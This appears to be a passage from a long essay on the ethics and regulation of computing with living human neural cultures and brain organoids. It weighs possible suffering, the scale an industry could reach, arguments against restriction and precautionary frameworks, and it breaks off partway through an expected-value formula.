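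Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. He says the group removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw a detailed discussion as a threat to their marketing. If he is right, companies resisted even a mention of the problem before anyone had a product that might suffer.

The comparison with farming is weaker in other respects. People have eaten meat throughout history and many don't like the substitutes, but a firm that rents neurons for computing already has a cheaper substitute in silicon. Rich countries phased out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, less than ten years after signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, even though refrigerators and spray cans everywhere contained them. It helped that manufacturers could switch to substitutes.

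Little money is at stake so far. At the list price, 1,000 CL1s would cost $35 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the $20 billion stock market valuation DayOne was hoping for in March, so DayOne could abandon the order with little loss. Cortical Labs could not, because neural computing is its whole business. A lobby for the technology would become powerful only if many more firms came to depend on it.

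There is also strong evidence that chickens suffer, but very little that neural cultures do. The campaigners can reply that they are comparing the politics of the two industries, not how much chickens and cultures suffer now. The lack of evidence might even make reform harder, because a culture that suffered would look the same as one that didn't. A caged hen can limp, cry out or lose her feathers, and a photograph of her can change people's minds.

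The farming example is a good reason to set rules before companies depend on neural computing, but it isn't evidence that they soon will. Drug testing may make them dependent sooner, since laboratories can't replace human neurons with silicon and would have reason to oppose a badly worded ban.

### How large could an industry become?

A thousand CL1s with 800,000 neurons each would hold 800 million neurons, less than 1 per cent of the number in a human brain. A chicken has about 220 million, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, so the thousand machines would hold about as many neurons as four chickens. People who fear suffering on a huge scale must be imagining a much larger industry.

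The International Energy Agency puts data centres' electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17 per cent from about 415 in 2024. The 2025 figure is an average of 55.4 gigawatts over the year. If biological computers one day used 1 per cent as much, they would draw an average of 554 megawatts.

A supply of 554 megawatts would run 22 million CL1s at 25 watts each. They would hold about 18 trillion neurons, the number in 206 human brains. With 200,000 neurons per machine, the total would fall to about 50 brains' worth. If engineers matched the efficiency of a 20-watt human brain, the same electricity would support 28 million brains' worth of neurons. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would almost double all of these totals.

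At the bulk price of $20,000 each, 22 million CL1s would cost around $440 billion. That is more than the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2025, which the IEA puts at just over $400 billion. A company would need to get far more useful computing per dollar and per watt before it built on this scale. The changes that made neurons worth buying could therefore also multiply the amount of tissue that might suffer.

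Cheaper computing usually attracts new uses, although a customer who needs a fixed amount of computing can buy fewer neurons if each does more. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If neural computing followed the same pattern, more efficient neurons would lead to more tissue being used.

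The human brain is an extreme benchmark, because it supports at least 130,000 times as many neurons per watt as current machines. But a data centre could hold a lot of tissue at much lower efficiency. Machines 130 times as efficient as a CL1, a thousandth of the brain's advantage, would support about 27,000 brains' worth of neurons on 1 per cent of data-centre power.

### Neurons are not victims

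These totals estimate how much tissue an industry might keep alive, not how much suffering it might cause. If no culture can feel anything, there would be no suffering at any scale. If cultures can suffer, the amount depends on how bad each one's experience is and how many separate subjects there are.

Some people use neuron counts to compare the welfare of different animals. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so on the simplest version of this view, a given amount of welfare counts 390 times as much in a human as in a chicken. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver argues against relying on these counts. Nobody has shown that the number of active neurons in a brain region predicts how much pain a person feels. In some studies, people who are more sensitive to pain have a thicker cortex in one area, while other studies link greater pain to less tissue in pain-related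 regions. The pattern of activity and its connections seem to matter more than the number of cells.

Intelligence tends to increase with the number of neurons, but it too is a poor guide to suffering. Most people don't think a child's pain matters less than an adult's because the child would score lower on a test. Shriver notes that intelligence might even make suffering milder, since people can tell themselves that a pain will soon be over. An animal or a neuron culture that can't do this might find the same pain worse.

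Shriver would treat the neuron count as one piece of evidence among several, alongside tests of what an animal can do. The count matters because any capacity for suffering needs some minimum number of neurons. To feel pain, for example, an animal probably has to represent where in the body the pain is and how strong it is, and connect it with a response. The number needed may be small, since bees solve problems and seem to play. But adding neurons to a dish doesn't necessarily provide any of these functions.

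Counting subjects leads to very different totals from counting neurons. The table uses 1 per cent of data-centre power throughout.

| Scenario | Brains' worth of neurons | Separate cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Today's CL1s | 206 | 22 million |
| Brain-like efficiency, 800,000 neurons per culture | 28 million | 3 trillion |
| Brain-like efficiency, 86 billion neurons per culture | 28 million | 28 million |

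If each culture were one subject and all subjects counted equally, a data centre full of today's CL1s would have nearly as many victims as one full of brain-sized tissue. If every neuron counted equally, the brain-sized tissue would matter about 134,000 times as much. Greater efficiency therefore increases the number of subjects only if engineers use it to keep more cultures. Enlarging each culture instead would leave the number about the same, but may make each one much more likely to feel something.

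Even the assumption that each culture contains one subject is a guess. Two organoids fused into an assembloid might contain two subjects, one or none. Subjects might also overlap and share some experiences. If two subjects shared a single pain, one could argue that it was twice as bad because both felt it, or no worse because there was only one pain.

Metzinger suggests counting moments of suffering instead of subjects. The unit would be the shortest moment in which a system experiences a bad state as its own and can't distance itself from it. The frequency of these moments would be a first measure of suffering, with their intensity added later. This avoids assuming that every culture suffers equally or all the time, and it works for short-lived tissue. If cultures lasted six months, 22 million machines would use 44 million cultures a year. That would double the count of subjects but not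 the count of moments. However, using this measure would first require a way to detect such moments in a dish.

The chickens that people eat in a year have about 15 quintillion neurons in total, as many as some 177 million human brains. The most efficient scenario in the table has about a sixth as many neurons as the chickens. The comparison is rough, because the chickens aren't all alive at once. Still, biological computing could match factory farming in neuron count only after an enormous improvement in technology, and neuron count is itself a doubtful measure.

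### Do digital minds matter more?

Some readers of the forum posts thought the campaign had chosen the wrong target. One thought tissue playing Pong was very unlikely to be more sentient than a modern language model. Another reader thought the tissue was vastly more likely to be sentient than the computer, and argued that it could have good or bad experiences without understanding Pong.

Much of the disagreement comes from different theories of mind. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of. They have little reason to think the Pong culture more likely than a language model to have experiences, because the culture did very little, while a language model can plan, use information in many ways and hold a conversation. People who think experience depends on features of living cells will draw the opposite conclusion. Neither commenter's evidence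 is strong. A language model can describe pain because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. And the claim that tissue can feel without representing anything conflicts with most theories of consciousness, as Croxford and Bayne's argument about organoids illustrates.

In the comments on the March post, a reader asked why a data centre made of neurons would be worse than the ones that companies already build. Another replied that sentience may not be limited to neurons, but one can still think it more likely in them. That explains why a single neural machine might be more worrying than a single digital one, but which technology deserves more attention also depends on scale. AI on silicon is already used on a vast scale, while neural computing hardly exists. If a large digital system were a tenth as likely to be sentient as a neural culture, but digital systems were a million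 times as numerous, a campaigner who cared about expected suffering would start with the digital systems.

A ban poses a second difficulty for anyone who thinks digital minds could suffer. If neurons ever did the same work as AI chips, banning the use of neurons would send that work back to the chips. The ban would reduce suffering only if the chips were less likely to suffer or suffered less for the same work.

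Novel Minds Project replies that most voters find it easier to imagine sentience in advanced living tissue than in a computer, so it makes sense to begin where public feeling is strongest and extend the rules to digital minds later. In the forum post *Let's not farm human brains*, epistemicfool (2026) makes a similar case for acting on neural computing. The author is unsure which kind of system is more likely to be conscious, but thinks that because the public dislikes the technology, action would take little effort for the good it might do. The author also admits to having no clear idea what that action should be.

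The plan could backfire, as Novel Minds Project partly concedes. If people support a ban because the cells are human, they may conclude from the ban that only human or living material deserves protection, which would make it harder to protect a digital mind. To set a useful precedent, a law would have to name possible sentience as its reason, and lawmakers would then lose some of the support that came from public disgust. The law could still create something useful, such as an official body with experience of judging whether an unfamiliar system might be sentient.

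### What if the tissue felt fine?

A conscious culture might have only neutral experiences, or even enjoy its work. In *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai say it is at least possible for a system like DishBrain to come to feel unpredictable pulses as pain and predictable ones as pleasure. They also ask whether using organic computers for mental work would be any worse than using an ox to pull a cart.

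If DishBrain's cultures had felt the orderly pulses as pleasant and the noise as unpleasant, they would have spent much more time on the unpleasant signal. The noise after a miss lasted 40 times as long as the pulses after a hit, so a culture would have needed 40 hits for every miss to make the times equal. Few rallies had more than three hits. This calculation ignores intensity and the pulses that showed where the ball was, but it suggests that engineers who choose signals only for their effect on performance could accidentally give a culture a bad life.

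Kagan told Savulescu and colleagues that such cultures couldn't be distressed, because there was no evidence that they had experiences, and couldn't feel pain, because they had no pain receptors. He added that neurons evolved to process information and that leaving them without any stimulation is unnatural. The lack of evidence is a fair point about DishBrain. The other two arguments are less persuasive. Suffering doesn't require pain receptors, as grief and fear show. Even if stimulation is natural for a neuron, some kinds could be bad for a subject made of neurons.

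A company could try to design the suffering out. Under Metzinger's conditions for suffering, a conscious system with no negative states, or no sense of itself, couldn't suffer. But he expects suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps a system learn faster, because a bad feeling that the system can't switch off would motivate it in every task. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) examines whether a system could have the useful effects of pain without the suffering, and concludes that this is doubtful. It is an open question for neural cultures. The training at Santa Cruz didn't seem to depend on the organoids disliking anything, but a method that works for one simple task might not work for a more general learner.

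If cultures can have pleasant experiences, the case for a halt depends partly on how much weight a person gives to preventing suffering. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness, so a serious risk of misery can justify a ban even if many cultures would enjoy their lives. For someone who gives the two equal weight, it matters which is more likely, and a halt would prevent a great deal of happiness if cultures tended to have good lives. Others would object even if the cultures were contented. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, suggests that hours of Pong might not be painful, but that creating a sentient being solely to play it could still be troubling. Unlike an ox, which has a life outside its work, a culture in a CL1 has only the signals that its customers send.

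## What are the arguments against restricting it?

Opponents of restrictions argue that society already allows worse, that restrictions would harm animals and patients, that it is too early to legislate, or that rules meant for computing would damage medicine. They seldom claim that neural tissue could never suffer. Most of these arguments come from debates about organoid research, and they are more convincing as a case for research than for selling computing power.

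### The comparison with mice

Laboratories may legally use mice in painful experiments, even though mice can certainly suffer. Ishida and colleagues, writing for the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, argue that a society that accepts this cannot consistently ban research on organoids just because organoids might be sentient. The same reasoning would give it an even stronger case for banning painful experiments on mice.

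The objection that organoid researchers would be creating a being in order to harm it would also apply to existing research on mice. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of mice that researchers engineer to have human diseases. These mice are ill from birth, yet the practice is generally considered justifiable under proper ethical codes.

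Others think it matters that organoids are human. Lavazza (2020) argues in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* that an organoid with some awareness would deserve special consideration because of both its experiences and its human origin. On this view, which extends Kant's ethics, nobody may use such an organoid merely as a means, even to study consciousness.

In *Regulating Possibly Sentient Human Cerebral Organoids*, Browning and Veit (2023) reply to a later paper by Zilio and Lavazza that also treats the kind of being an organoid is as important. Browning and Veit find no good explanation of why this should matter, and suspect that the intuition that it does reflects an inflated sense of human importance. They seem right about simple tissue. People usually justify protecting humans more than mice by pointing to things like plans, self-awareness and relationships, and an organoid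 with a few crude feelings would have none of these.

A better reply is that consistency alone doesn't determine which practice should change. Someone who thinks painful research on mice is wrong can consistently oppose both. Research on mice also comes with conditions. British law requires scientists to replace, reduce and refine their use of animals, and officials weigh the harm against the benefit before they authorise a project. Ishida and colleagues want something similar for organoids. They think the justification must be stronger the closer a tissue comes to sentience, and researchers would have to show that no less troubling method would do.

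Computing would struggle to pass this test. If a firm asked to use mice to sort images of handwritten digits, an ethics committee would ask why it didn't use a computer. The same question applies to using a culture to steer an agent around a grid, which a three-line program does better. FinalSpark doesn't ask its users what they plan to do, so nobody can weigh the benefit. According to *Creation and use of organoids in biomedical research and healthcare*, a review of the ethical debate, people who favour using organoids that might be conscious tend to attach conditions. One is a real or potential medical need, which fraud detection doesn't meet.

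A seller could answer that people also race horses and raise chickens for cheap meat, with no medical benefit. But this argument relies on practices that many people already think are wrong, and the campaigners don't want to repeat factory farming.

The comparison with mice is therefore an argument against banning all research. It gives some support to licensing tissue that might be sentient, but not to licensing today's cultures on grounds of suffering. Ishida and colleagues want neither a ban nor animal-style review for tissue with no plausible sign of sentience, which probably includes everything now on sale.

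### Would animals suffer instead?

If researchers can't use organoids, some will use animals instead. Ishida and colleagues warn that a ban based on a remote possibility of sentience could have "perverse outcomes", because the animals would probably suffer far more than the organoids they replaced.

A little arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose that *n* organoids can replace one animal, that each organoid has a probability *p* of being sentient, and that a sentient organoid would suffer an amount *s*. If the animal would suffer an amount *a*, using the organoids reduces expected suffering when

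*n · p · s < a*.

If 100 organoids replace one mouse, and a sentient organoid would suffer as much as the mouse, the organoids are the better choice as long as the chance that each is sentient is below 1 in 100. Most scientists would probably put the chance for present organoids well below that.

In *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (2021), the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki makes a more general case against erring on the side of caution. A regulator can fail to recognise moral status that a tissue has, or attribute moral status to a tissue that lacks it. Żuradzki complains that many ethicists count only the harm from the first mistake. The second is harmful too, because society loses the benefits of the research and no organoid gains anything. People who would ban research over even a very slight chance of the first mistake therefore need to justify doing so.

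Ishida and colleagues cite Żuradzki's paper when they warn that a ban could increase suffering overall. But Żuradzki's table of outcomes lists "no harm" whenever a regulator bans the research, and leaves out the animals that scientists might use instead. Including them would strengthen the case against a ban, because those animals would suffer whether or not the organoids could have suffered.

*Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* offers one answer to Żuradzki. A regulator may reasonably act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is very bad, but that doesn't explain why it should choose a ban. Żuradzki considers only permitting or prohibiting the research, and in a footnote sets aside the option of limiting it. Browning and Veit point out that protection can be weak for a being with minimal consciousness and stronger for one with a richer mental life. A minimally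 conscious organoid would probably have few interests beyond not suffering, so scientists could still use it in many ways. With limits of this kind, overestimating an organoid's mental life would do much less harm than a ban would.

It is also unclear how many animals organoids save, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes the question as contested. A company could use fewer animals by testing many compounds on organoids first and then testing only the most promising on animals. The British government counts organoids among the alternatives it wants to encourage. Presley, Samsa and Dubljević add in *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* (2022) that human organoids can reflect the human brain more precisely than animals do.

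But organoid research uses animals too. Many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. The Nuffield Council reports that one mouse yields about 6.3 millilitres, enough for 64 to 192 organoids. In the example above, the gel for the 100 organoids that replaced one mouse would take between half a mouse and one and a half mice to produce. The exchange might therefore save no mice, at least until laboratories switch to another gel.

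Transplants could further increase demand for animals. An organoid transplanted into a rat's brain gets a blood supply and connects to the rat's neurons, so it matures further than it would in a dish. Researchers who want more mature tissue have a reason to use more rats. Scientists also use animals to check whether organoids develop realistically and to test the safety of drugs suggested by organoid research.

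The animal-welfare argument still holds wherever an organoid replaces a painful experiment on an animal. It barely applies to computing, where the neurons don't replace animals. A customer who couldn't rent neurons to control a robot would use silicon chips instead. A commercial moratorium would put animals at risk only if it also stopped drug researchers from using the cultures.

### What patients could lose

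Neuroscientists can't watch a living human brain form in the womb, and they rarely get living brain tissue to experiment on. They study animals instead, but drugs for brain disorders often look promising in animals and then fail in people, partly because the brains differ. Organoids let researchers "really work with human neurons", as the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca said in Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026).

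The best example so far is Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and the nervous system. According to the Nuffield Council, researchers studying it with assembloids saw that neurons didn't migrate normally from one region to another. They identified a possible cause, then found a drug that restored normal migration in the assembloids. The drug is now going through safety tests in animals before clinical trials. Without assembloids, it would have been very hard or impossible to see the defect as it happened.

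Other groups have grown organoids from the cells of people with Alzheimer's disease and used them to screen drugs developed for other conditions. In a 2023 study, human organoids transplanted into mice repaired damage from strokes. Cells separated from the same organoids did not, which suggests that the tissue's structure matters. Treating people this way is still a distant prospect.

Patient advocates at the Asilomar Conference said they didn't want organoid research to slow down, because it offers hope to families affected by Rett syndrome, severe autism, Alzheimer's disease or brain injury, for which few treatments exist. But they also wanted oversight strong enough to prevent an ethical failure that could undermine support for the field. They worried about clinics selling unproven "organoid therapies" to desperate families, as some already do with stem cells. Their position therefore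 supports rules that let research continue.

None of the medical work described so far used neurons as a computer. A ban on selling neural computing wouldn't affect that work, as long as the law's definition of neural computing excluded it. Supporters of neural computing need to show that connecting neurons to software adds something.

Computing with living neurons might help medical research. Epilepsy and dementia change how networks of neurons behave, so a researcher may learn more from how a culture responds to signals than from whether its cells survive. Neuroscience News' *DishBrain*, which reprints a 2023 Cortical Labs press release, says the technology could speed up understanding of both diseases. In the same release, the bioethicist Christopher Gyngell says that most cell lines in medical research come from people of European ancestry, which can hide side effects that depend on a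 person's genes. Testing drugs on cells from more varied donors could reveal those side effects. This is a good reason to use more varied cells, whether or not they are connected to a computer.

Some researchers may need companies to sell them access to living neurons. A small hospital laboratory may not be able to grow neurons for three months and keep them alive. If it could no longer rent a culture for a week, it might not do its experiment. Income from computing customers could also help pay for better equipment for medicine, and a moratorium would cut off that income.

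These harms are probably limited. Thomas Hartung told Spichak that remote access is useful for getting to know the systems, but that scientists still need to run systematic experiments in person. Research money also comes from the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, which have put millions of dollars into computing with organoids. A moratorium that still allowed sales to approved medical projects would avoid much of the harm, but a ban on the machines themselves would not.

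### Is it too early?

Hartung also told Spichak that the experiments are still "so far away" from being relevant to ethicists. Scientific bodies also see nothing to protect yet. In guidelines updated in 2025, the International Society for Stem Cell Research finds no evidence that any brain organoid feels pain or is conscious, according to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*.

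Waiting also has a practical advantage, because a law written today would have to rely on guesses about which features of a tissue matter. It might, for instance, limit the number of neurons, which is a poor guide to sentience. Companies could then legally build small but worrying assembloids, while large, harmless cultures would be banned. Changing such a law may take years.

Ishida and colleagues also call it a "red herring" to suggest that organoids will soon be conscious in anything like the human way, or that an organoid might carry its donor's personality. They worry that such fears distract people from real problems. For example, donors may not know what scientists do with their cells, and genetic data from an organoid could reveal a donor's risk of disease.

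But nobody in this debate has shown that attention to sentience reduces attention to other issues. The Nuffield Council's report covers sentience, donors' consent, animal welfare and misleading publicity, so one body can consider them all. Ishida and colleagues themselves say it would be unwise to dismiss popular fears, because these may reflect a lack of trust in scientists.

Hartung's own practice also suggests that early attention to ethics is worthwhile. An ethicist attends all of his laboratory's meetings so that the group can discuss questions about consciousness or privacy before a problem arises. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* likewise calls for discussion of how scientists could anticipate or rule out suffering in organoids, and of the level of complexity at which such issues arise.

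Waiting is also risky if oversight moves more slowly than the science. The Asilomar Conference's report notes that the stem cell society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. The US National Academies published a major report on organoids in 2021, but they write such reports only when someone pays for them and may never write another. Several participants preferred to start monitoring now, while the risks are still theoretical. Monitoring would put little burden on researchers and would provide better evidence for a later law.

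The campaigners can accept almost everything the sceptics say about present tissue, because the campaigners' argument is about what happens once the industry has customers and lobbyists. To answer it, sceptics would have to show that governments could still act later. They have a fairly good case for the next few years, because the industry is tiny and neurons are so far from competing with silicon. But for the same reasons, a narrow moratorium would affect few people. Drug researchers are the main exception, so the harm done by acting early depends mostly on how well a moratorium protects them.

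### The fear of a backlash

Some of the strongest criticism of neural computing comes from scientists who use organoids for medicine. In *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, written for the health news site STAT, Molteni (2025) reported that scientists at the Asilomar meeting said claims by computing firms, and phrases such as "organoid intelligence", could cause a backlash. Molteni writes that the arrival of computing has been a "rather unwelcome development" for the people who founded organoid research to study psychiatric and developmental disorders.

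Pașca made a similar complaint to The New York Times (2025), saying that "the P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done". One company, Biological Black Box in Baltimore, claims to be building "a new computing life form". The fear is that politicians will believe such marketing claims and write rules for all neural organoids, including those used in medical research. A law that treated every organoid as a possible mind could then delay a drug for Timothy syndrome.

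This is a reason to word any restriction carefully, but it doesn't show that restricting computing would be wrong. It may even support separate rules for computing. If the public becomes alarmed about companies selling human neurons as processors, politicians could respond with a law that covers only that business and leaves medical laboratories alone. Otherwise, they might pass a broader law. Medical researchers would lose little from the narrower law, and some participants at Asilomar already doubted whether computing with neural tissue serves any compelling need.

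Separate rules could also harm medicine. A special law for neurons on chips could lead the public to think the tissue is dangerous, and people may not distinguish between an organoid in a computer and one in a hospital laboratory. Michigan Public reports that Pașca's work, which includes the pain-pathway assembloid and a human organoid in a rat's brain, has also disturbed people. Medical researchers would therefore still have to explain their work even if governments closed every computing firm.

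If exaggeration is the main problem, governments or journals could deal with it directly. Participants at Asilomar suggested that journals set standards for press releases and help correct misleading coverage. That would be far less disruptive than a moratorium, although journals can't control what companies write on their own websites.

### Who is making the arguments?

The second author of the working group's paper, Brett Kagan, is chief scientist of Cortical Labs. The group argues against prohibition, which could close his company. It also writes that it did not deal extensively with organoids linked to computers because it wanted to settle more basic questions first, so its case for organoid research isn't a considered defence of what Cortical Labs sells. Where the group does mention computing, it recommends "particular caution", because linking organoids to computers might help the organoids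 use information in more complex ways.

The working group supports its warning about research animals by citing a 2023 paper that Kagan led. He wrote it with several bioethicists, including Julian Savulescu and Tsutomu Sawai, who also signed the working group's paper. Spichak reports that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists. This can be useful, because ethicists who visit a laboratory are less likely to worry about things that can't happen. But an ethicist who relies on a company for access may find it harder to recommend closing the company.

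The working group does not represent only the industry, however. It includes Heather Browning and Walter Veit, who defend precautionary rules for organoids, and Julian Koplin, who, with Savulescu, has argued for moral limits on the research. Other participants also have interests. Medical researchers depend on public trust and funding, which gives them a reason to distance themselves from computing firms. Hartung, whose field is organoid intelligence, would lose from a ban on research.

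An advocate's interest in the outcome matters less when others can easily check the argument. Anyone can judge whether it is consistent to allow experiments on mice but forbid them on organoids. Predictions about benefits are harder for outsiders to check. In the 2023 press release, Kagan said that "biological intelligences will show similar energy efficiency" to the 20-watt human brain. The CL1, which Cortical Labs later began selling, supports far fewer neurons per watt than the brain.

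## How should regulators act when sentience cannot be tested?

A regulator who can't test for sentience might restrict work on tissue that feels nothing, which sacrifices money, knowledge and perhaps medical treatments, or might fail to protect a being that feels. Philosophers have proposed several ways to weigh these two mistakes. Most of the proposals give the same answer for the flat cultures now on sale, but they give different answers for tissue that is more like a brain.

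Two cases show where they differ. One is a flat culture of 800,000 cortical neurons, about the most a CL1 can hold. The other is an assembloid that nobody has built yet. It would have several cortical regions, a thalamus, input from a camera and touch sensors, and a reward circuit of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, but no complete brainstem.

### Missed suffering and false alarms

Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of her brain left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody told her why she had a feeding tube. Once she could use a keyboard, she described her fear and pain during treatment, and said she had wondered why she didn't eat. Birch (2024) opens *The Edge of Sentience* with her case to show that treating a conscious patient as unconscious is a more serious mistake than treating an unconscious patient as conscious.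 The first mistake caused Bainbridge terrible suffering, whereas the second would have required only a little time and some pain relief.

Doctors made a similar mistake with newborn babies. Until a campaign in the 1980s, they did not routinely give babies anaesthetics during surgery, and later evidence showed that the campaigners were right.

Caution was clearly right in both cases, partly because it required little sacrifice and partly because there was good reason to suspect sentience. Bainbridge had cycles of sleep and waking, and babies cry. A flat culture shows neither of these signs, and a ban on selling it could close a company. Birch accepts that false alarms do harm, especially when burdensome precautions draw attention away from other cases, but he considers this harm usually less serious and easier to control than the harm of overlooking sentience. That is plausible for a requirement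 to review experiments, but less so for a ban that delays a treatment, because patients may die in the meantime.

### How much doubt is enough?

The most cautious rule needs very little evidence. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, propose that people should treat organoids as conscious if nobody knows whether they are and treating them as unconscious may harm them. Researchers could then stop arguing about whether an organoid has experiences and ask what kinds it could have, which would help them work out what might harm it.

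But this rule covers almost everything, since nobody can prove that a slice of cortex feels nothing either. Niikawa and colleagues write about organoids, but Ishida and colleagues describe the differences between organoids and flat cultures as a matter of degree. If doubt alone is enough to trigger the rule, it covers flat cultures as well as assembloids and gives regulators no reason to treat them differently.

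In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2020) propose regulating research on an organoid only if it contains structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for conscious experience according to any serious and credible theory, popular or not. They include Merker's midbrain theory even though they describe the evidence for it as fairly weak. In practice, a recognisable midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex) would be enough to trigger regulation. Researchers would then have to go through the same kind of review as for animal experiments and show that simpler tissue wouldn't serve their purpose.

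The flat culture has none of these structures, so it would not need a review, but the assembloid would, however small. Read literally, the rule also covers the assembloids of thalamus and cortex that laboratories have made since 2019, although Birch and Browning thought the technology was "not there yet". Most scientists doubt that those assembloids feel anything, so the rule would produce many false alarms. Each would mean some paperwork and delay for a laboratory, which is tolerable if the reviewers work quickly.

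Koplin and Savulescu proposed graded restrictions in their 2019 paper on the moral limits of organoid research. Organoids that can't be conscious would need only the rules that apply to other human tissue. Organoids that might be conscious could be used only if the expected benefit were great enough and the research couldn't be done with unconscious material. Researchers would also have to use as few as possible and give them no greater capacity for suffering than the research required. Organoids that might develop advanced mental abilities would receive further protection.

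The grading makes sense, and the limit on the capacity for suffering is particularly relevant to the assembloid. The designers would have to explain why the assembloid needed a reward circuit. A firm that wanted the circuit only to speed up training would also have to explain why it couldn't use a silicon chip.

The line between the lowest two grades is harder to defend. Koplin and Savulescu would treat an organoid as unconscious until it resembled a fetal brain at 20 weeks. Birch and Browning reply that nobody knows when a fetus becomes sentient, and that other researchers have suggested 12 weeks as the cautious estimate. They think it would be better to look for signs of sentience in organoids directly, which might also teach us something about fetuses. The assembloid is also hard to grade this way because it has no fetal age. Its cortex might resemble one stage of development and its thalamus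 another, and it receives signals from a camera, which no fetus does.

A recent proposal would let the grades change as the science does. *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research* (Huang et al., 2026), summarised by the medical education site Omnicuris, recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk, and international coordination so that researchers can't move sensitive work to a country with weaker rules. It also warns that physical resemblance to a brain is a poor guide to experience. But a regulator who can't measure sentience has to grade tissue by something else, and most of the available measures are kinds of resemblance.

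### Birch's sentience candidates

Birch's book offers a more developed way to decide which resemblances matter. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. Birch calls a being that falls short an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly change that and human activity might be harming it. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends that governments ask whether something is a candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

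For Birch, sentience is a "realistic possibility" if a theory with real evidence behind it implies that the being could be sentient. These theories range from those that require a primate's prefrontal cortex to those that require only a midbrain, or something with the same function. Birch sets no minimum probability. British intelligence analysts use the same phrase only for a chance of at least 40 per cent, which Birch considers too high.

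Under Birch's proposed "brainstem rule", an organoid is a sentience candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Scientists disagree about what the brainstem contributes to experience, but they agree that a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not conscious. Doctors rely on this agreement when they remove organs from brain-dead donors.

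The rule describes only one way to become a candidate, so an organoid without a brainstem isn't automatically excluded. An artificial brainstem would also count if it registered the tissue's needs, decided which were most urgent, coordinated responses and regulated arousal. This matters for computing because cultures tire, and in one experiment they learned better with breaks, so engineers have a reason to build software that switches tissue between active and resting states. A simple timer wouldn't be an artificial brainstem, but a controller that monitored the tissue's condition, adjusted its nutrients and decided when it should wake would be much closer to one.

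Under this framework, the flat culture is not a candidate. It is probably not an investigation priority either, since more research is unlikely to reveal a brainstem in a layer of cortical neurons. The assembloid is harder to place. Its dopamine neurons come from the midbrain, but they don't amount to a working brainstem. Several cortical regions that exchange information might satisfy another credible theory, although supporters of such theories usually think a human cortex needs a brainstem to activate it. The assembloid is at least an investigation priority, and it would become a candidate if its makers added a system to regulate its arousal.

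A weakness of the framework is that a company could benefit from not investigating, because a being can fail to qualify as a sentience candidate when too little research has been done on it. Birch addresses this problem for animals by proposing that firms need a licence to farm an investigation priority, such as spiders. To get one, they would have to follow a code of practice and pay for research if the code required it. The same condition would suit companies that sell assembloids, because it could make them fund research they would otherwise have a reason to avoid.

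### Is the precaution proportionate?

Calling something a sentience candidate doesn't settle how people should treat it. Birch wants scientists to decide which beings are candidates and a panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens to decide how to treat them. The panel would hear from experts and then apply four tests to each proposed measure.

If regulators proposed a ban on selling the assembloid as computing equipment, the panel would first ask whether the ban is permissible in principle, which includes checking that it violates no absolute human right. It probably violates none. Birch argues that even when restricting research prevents medical breakthroughs, the restriction violates nobody's right to life.

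The next test is adequacy. A measure has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, by as much as any permissible measure could. A ban on sales may fail this test, because a university could still keep the same assembloid in its laboratory. The panel might therefore add ethical review of research.

A measure is reasonably necessary only if it imposes no greater burden than an adequate response requires. Birch gives the example of the European Union, which in 2018 banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies and left other pesticides alone. A ban that covered flat cultures as well as the assembloid would go further than the risk of suffering justifies.

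Finally, the measure has to be consistent with how society treats similar risks, and it shouldn't create a new risk as serious as the one it addresses. If a ban led scientists to use more mice, the panel would have to consider the harm to those mice. Birch would like the same review boards to handle animals and organoids, so that they could compare the harms directly.

Birch thinks that once an organoid is a candidate for sentience, both a targeted ban and a review system modelled on animal research are worth debating. Birch also rejects the idea that an organoid without a body must be safe from pain. The brain's pain circuits might become active in such tissue without any injury, as in phantom limb pain. The assembloid's makers therefore couldn't rely on its lack of a body as a precaution.

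The four tests don't produce a single correct answer, and another panel might decide differently. Birch sees this as unavoidable, because people disagree about how much suffering matters compared with knowledge or profit, and no expert can settle that for them. Companies would still need to know in advance what they may build, so a government that used panels would have to turn their recommendations into fixed rules and revise those rules when the evidence changed.

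### Multiplying probability by harm

Expected value offers a more exact method. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, described it in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018) as multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo found both this approach and precaution more plausible than treating every doubtful being as a thing. Applied to an industry, it means restricting the use of neural tissue when

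*p × n × b > B*,

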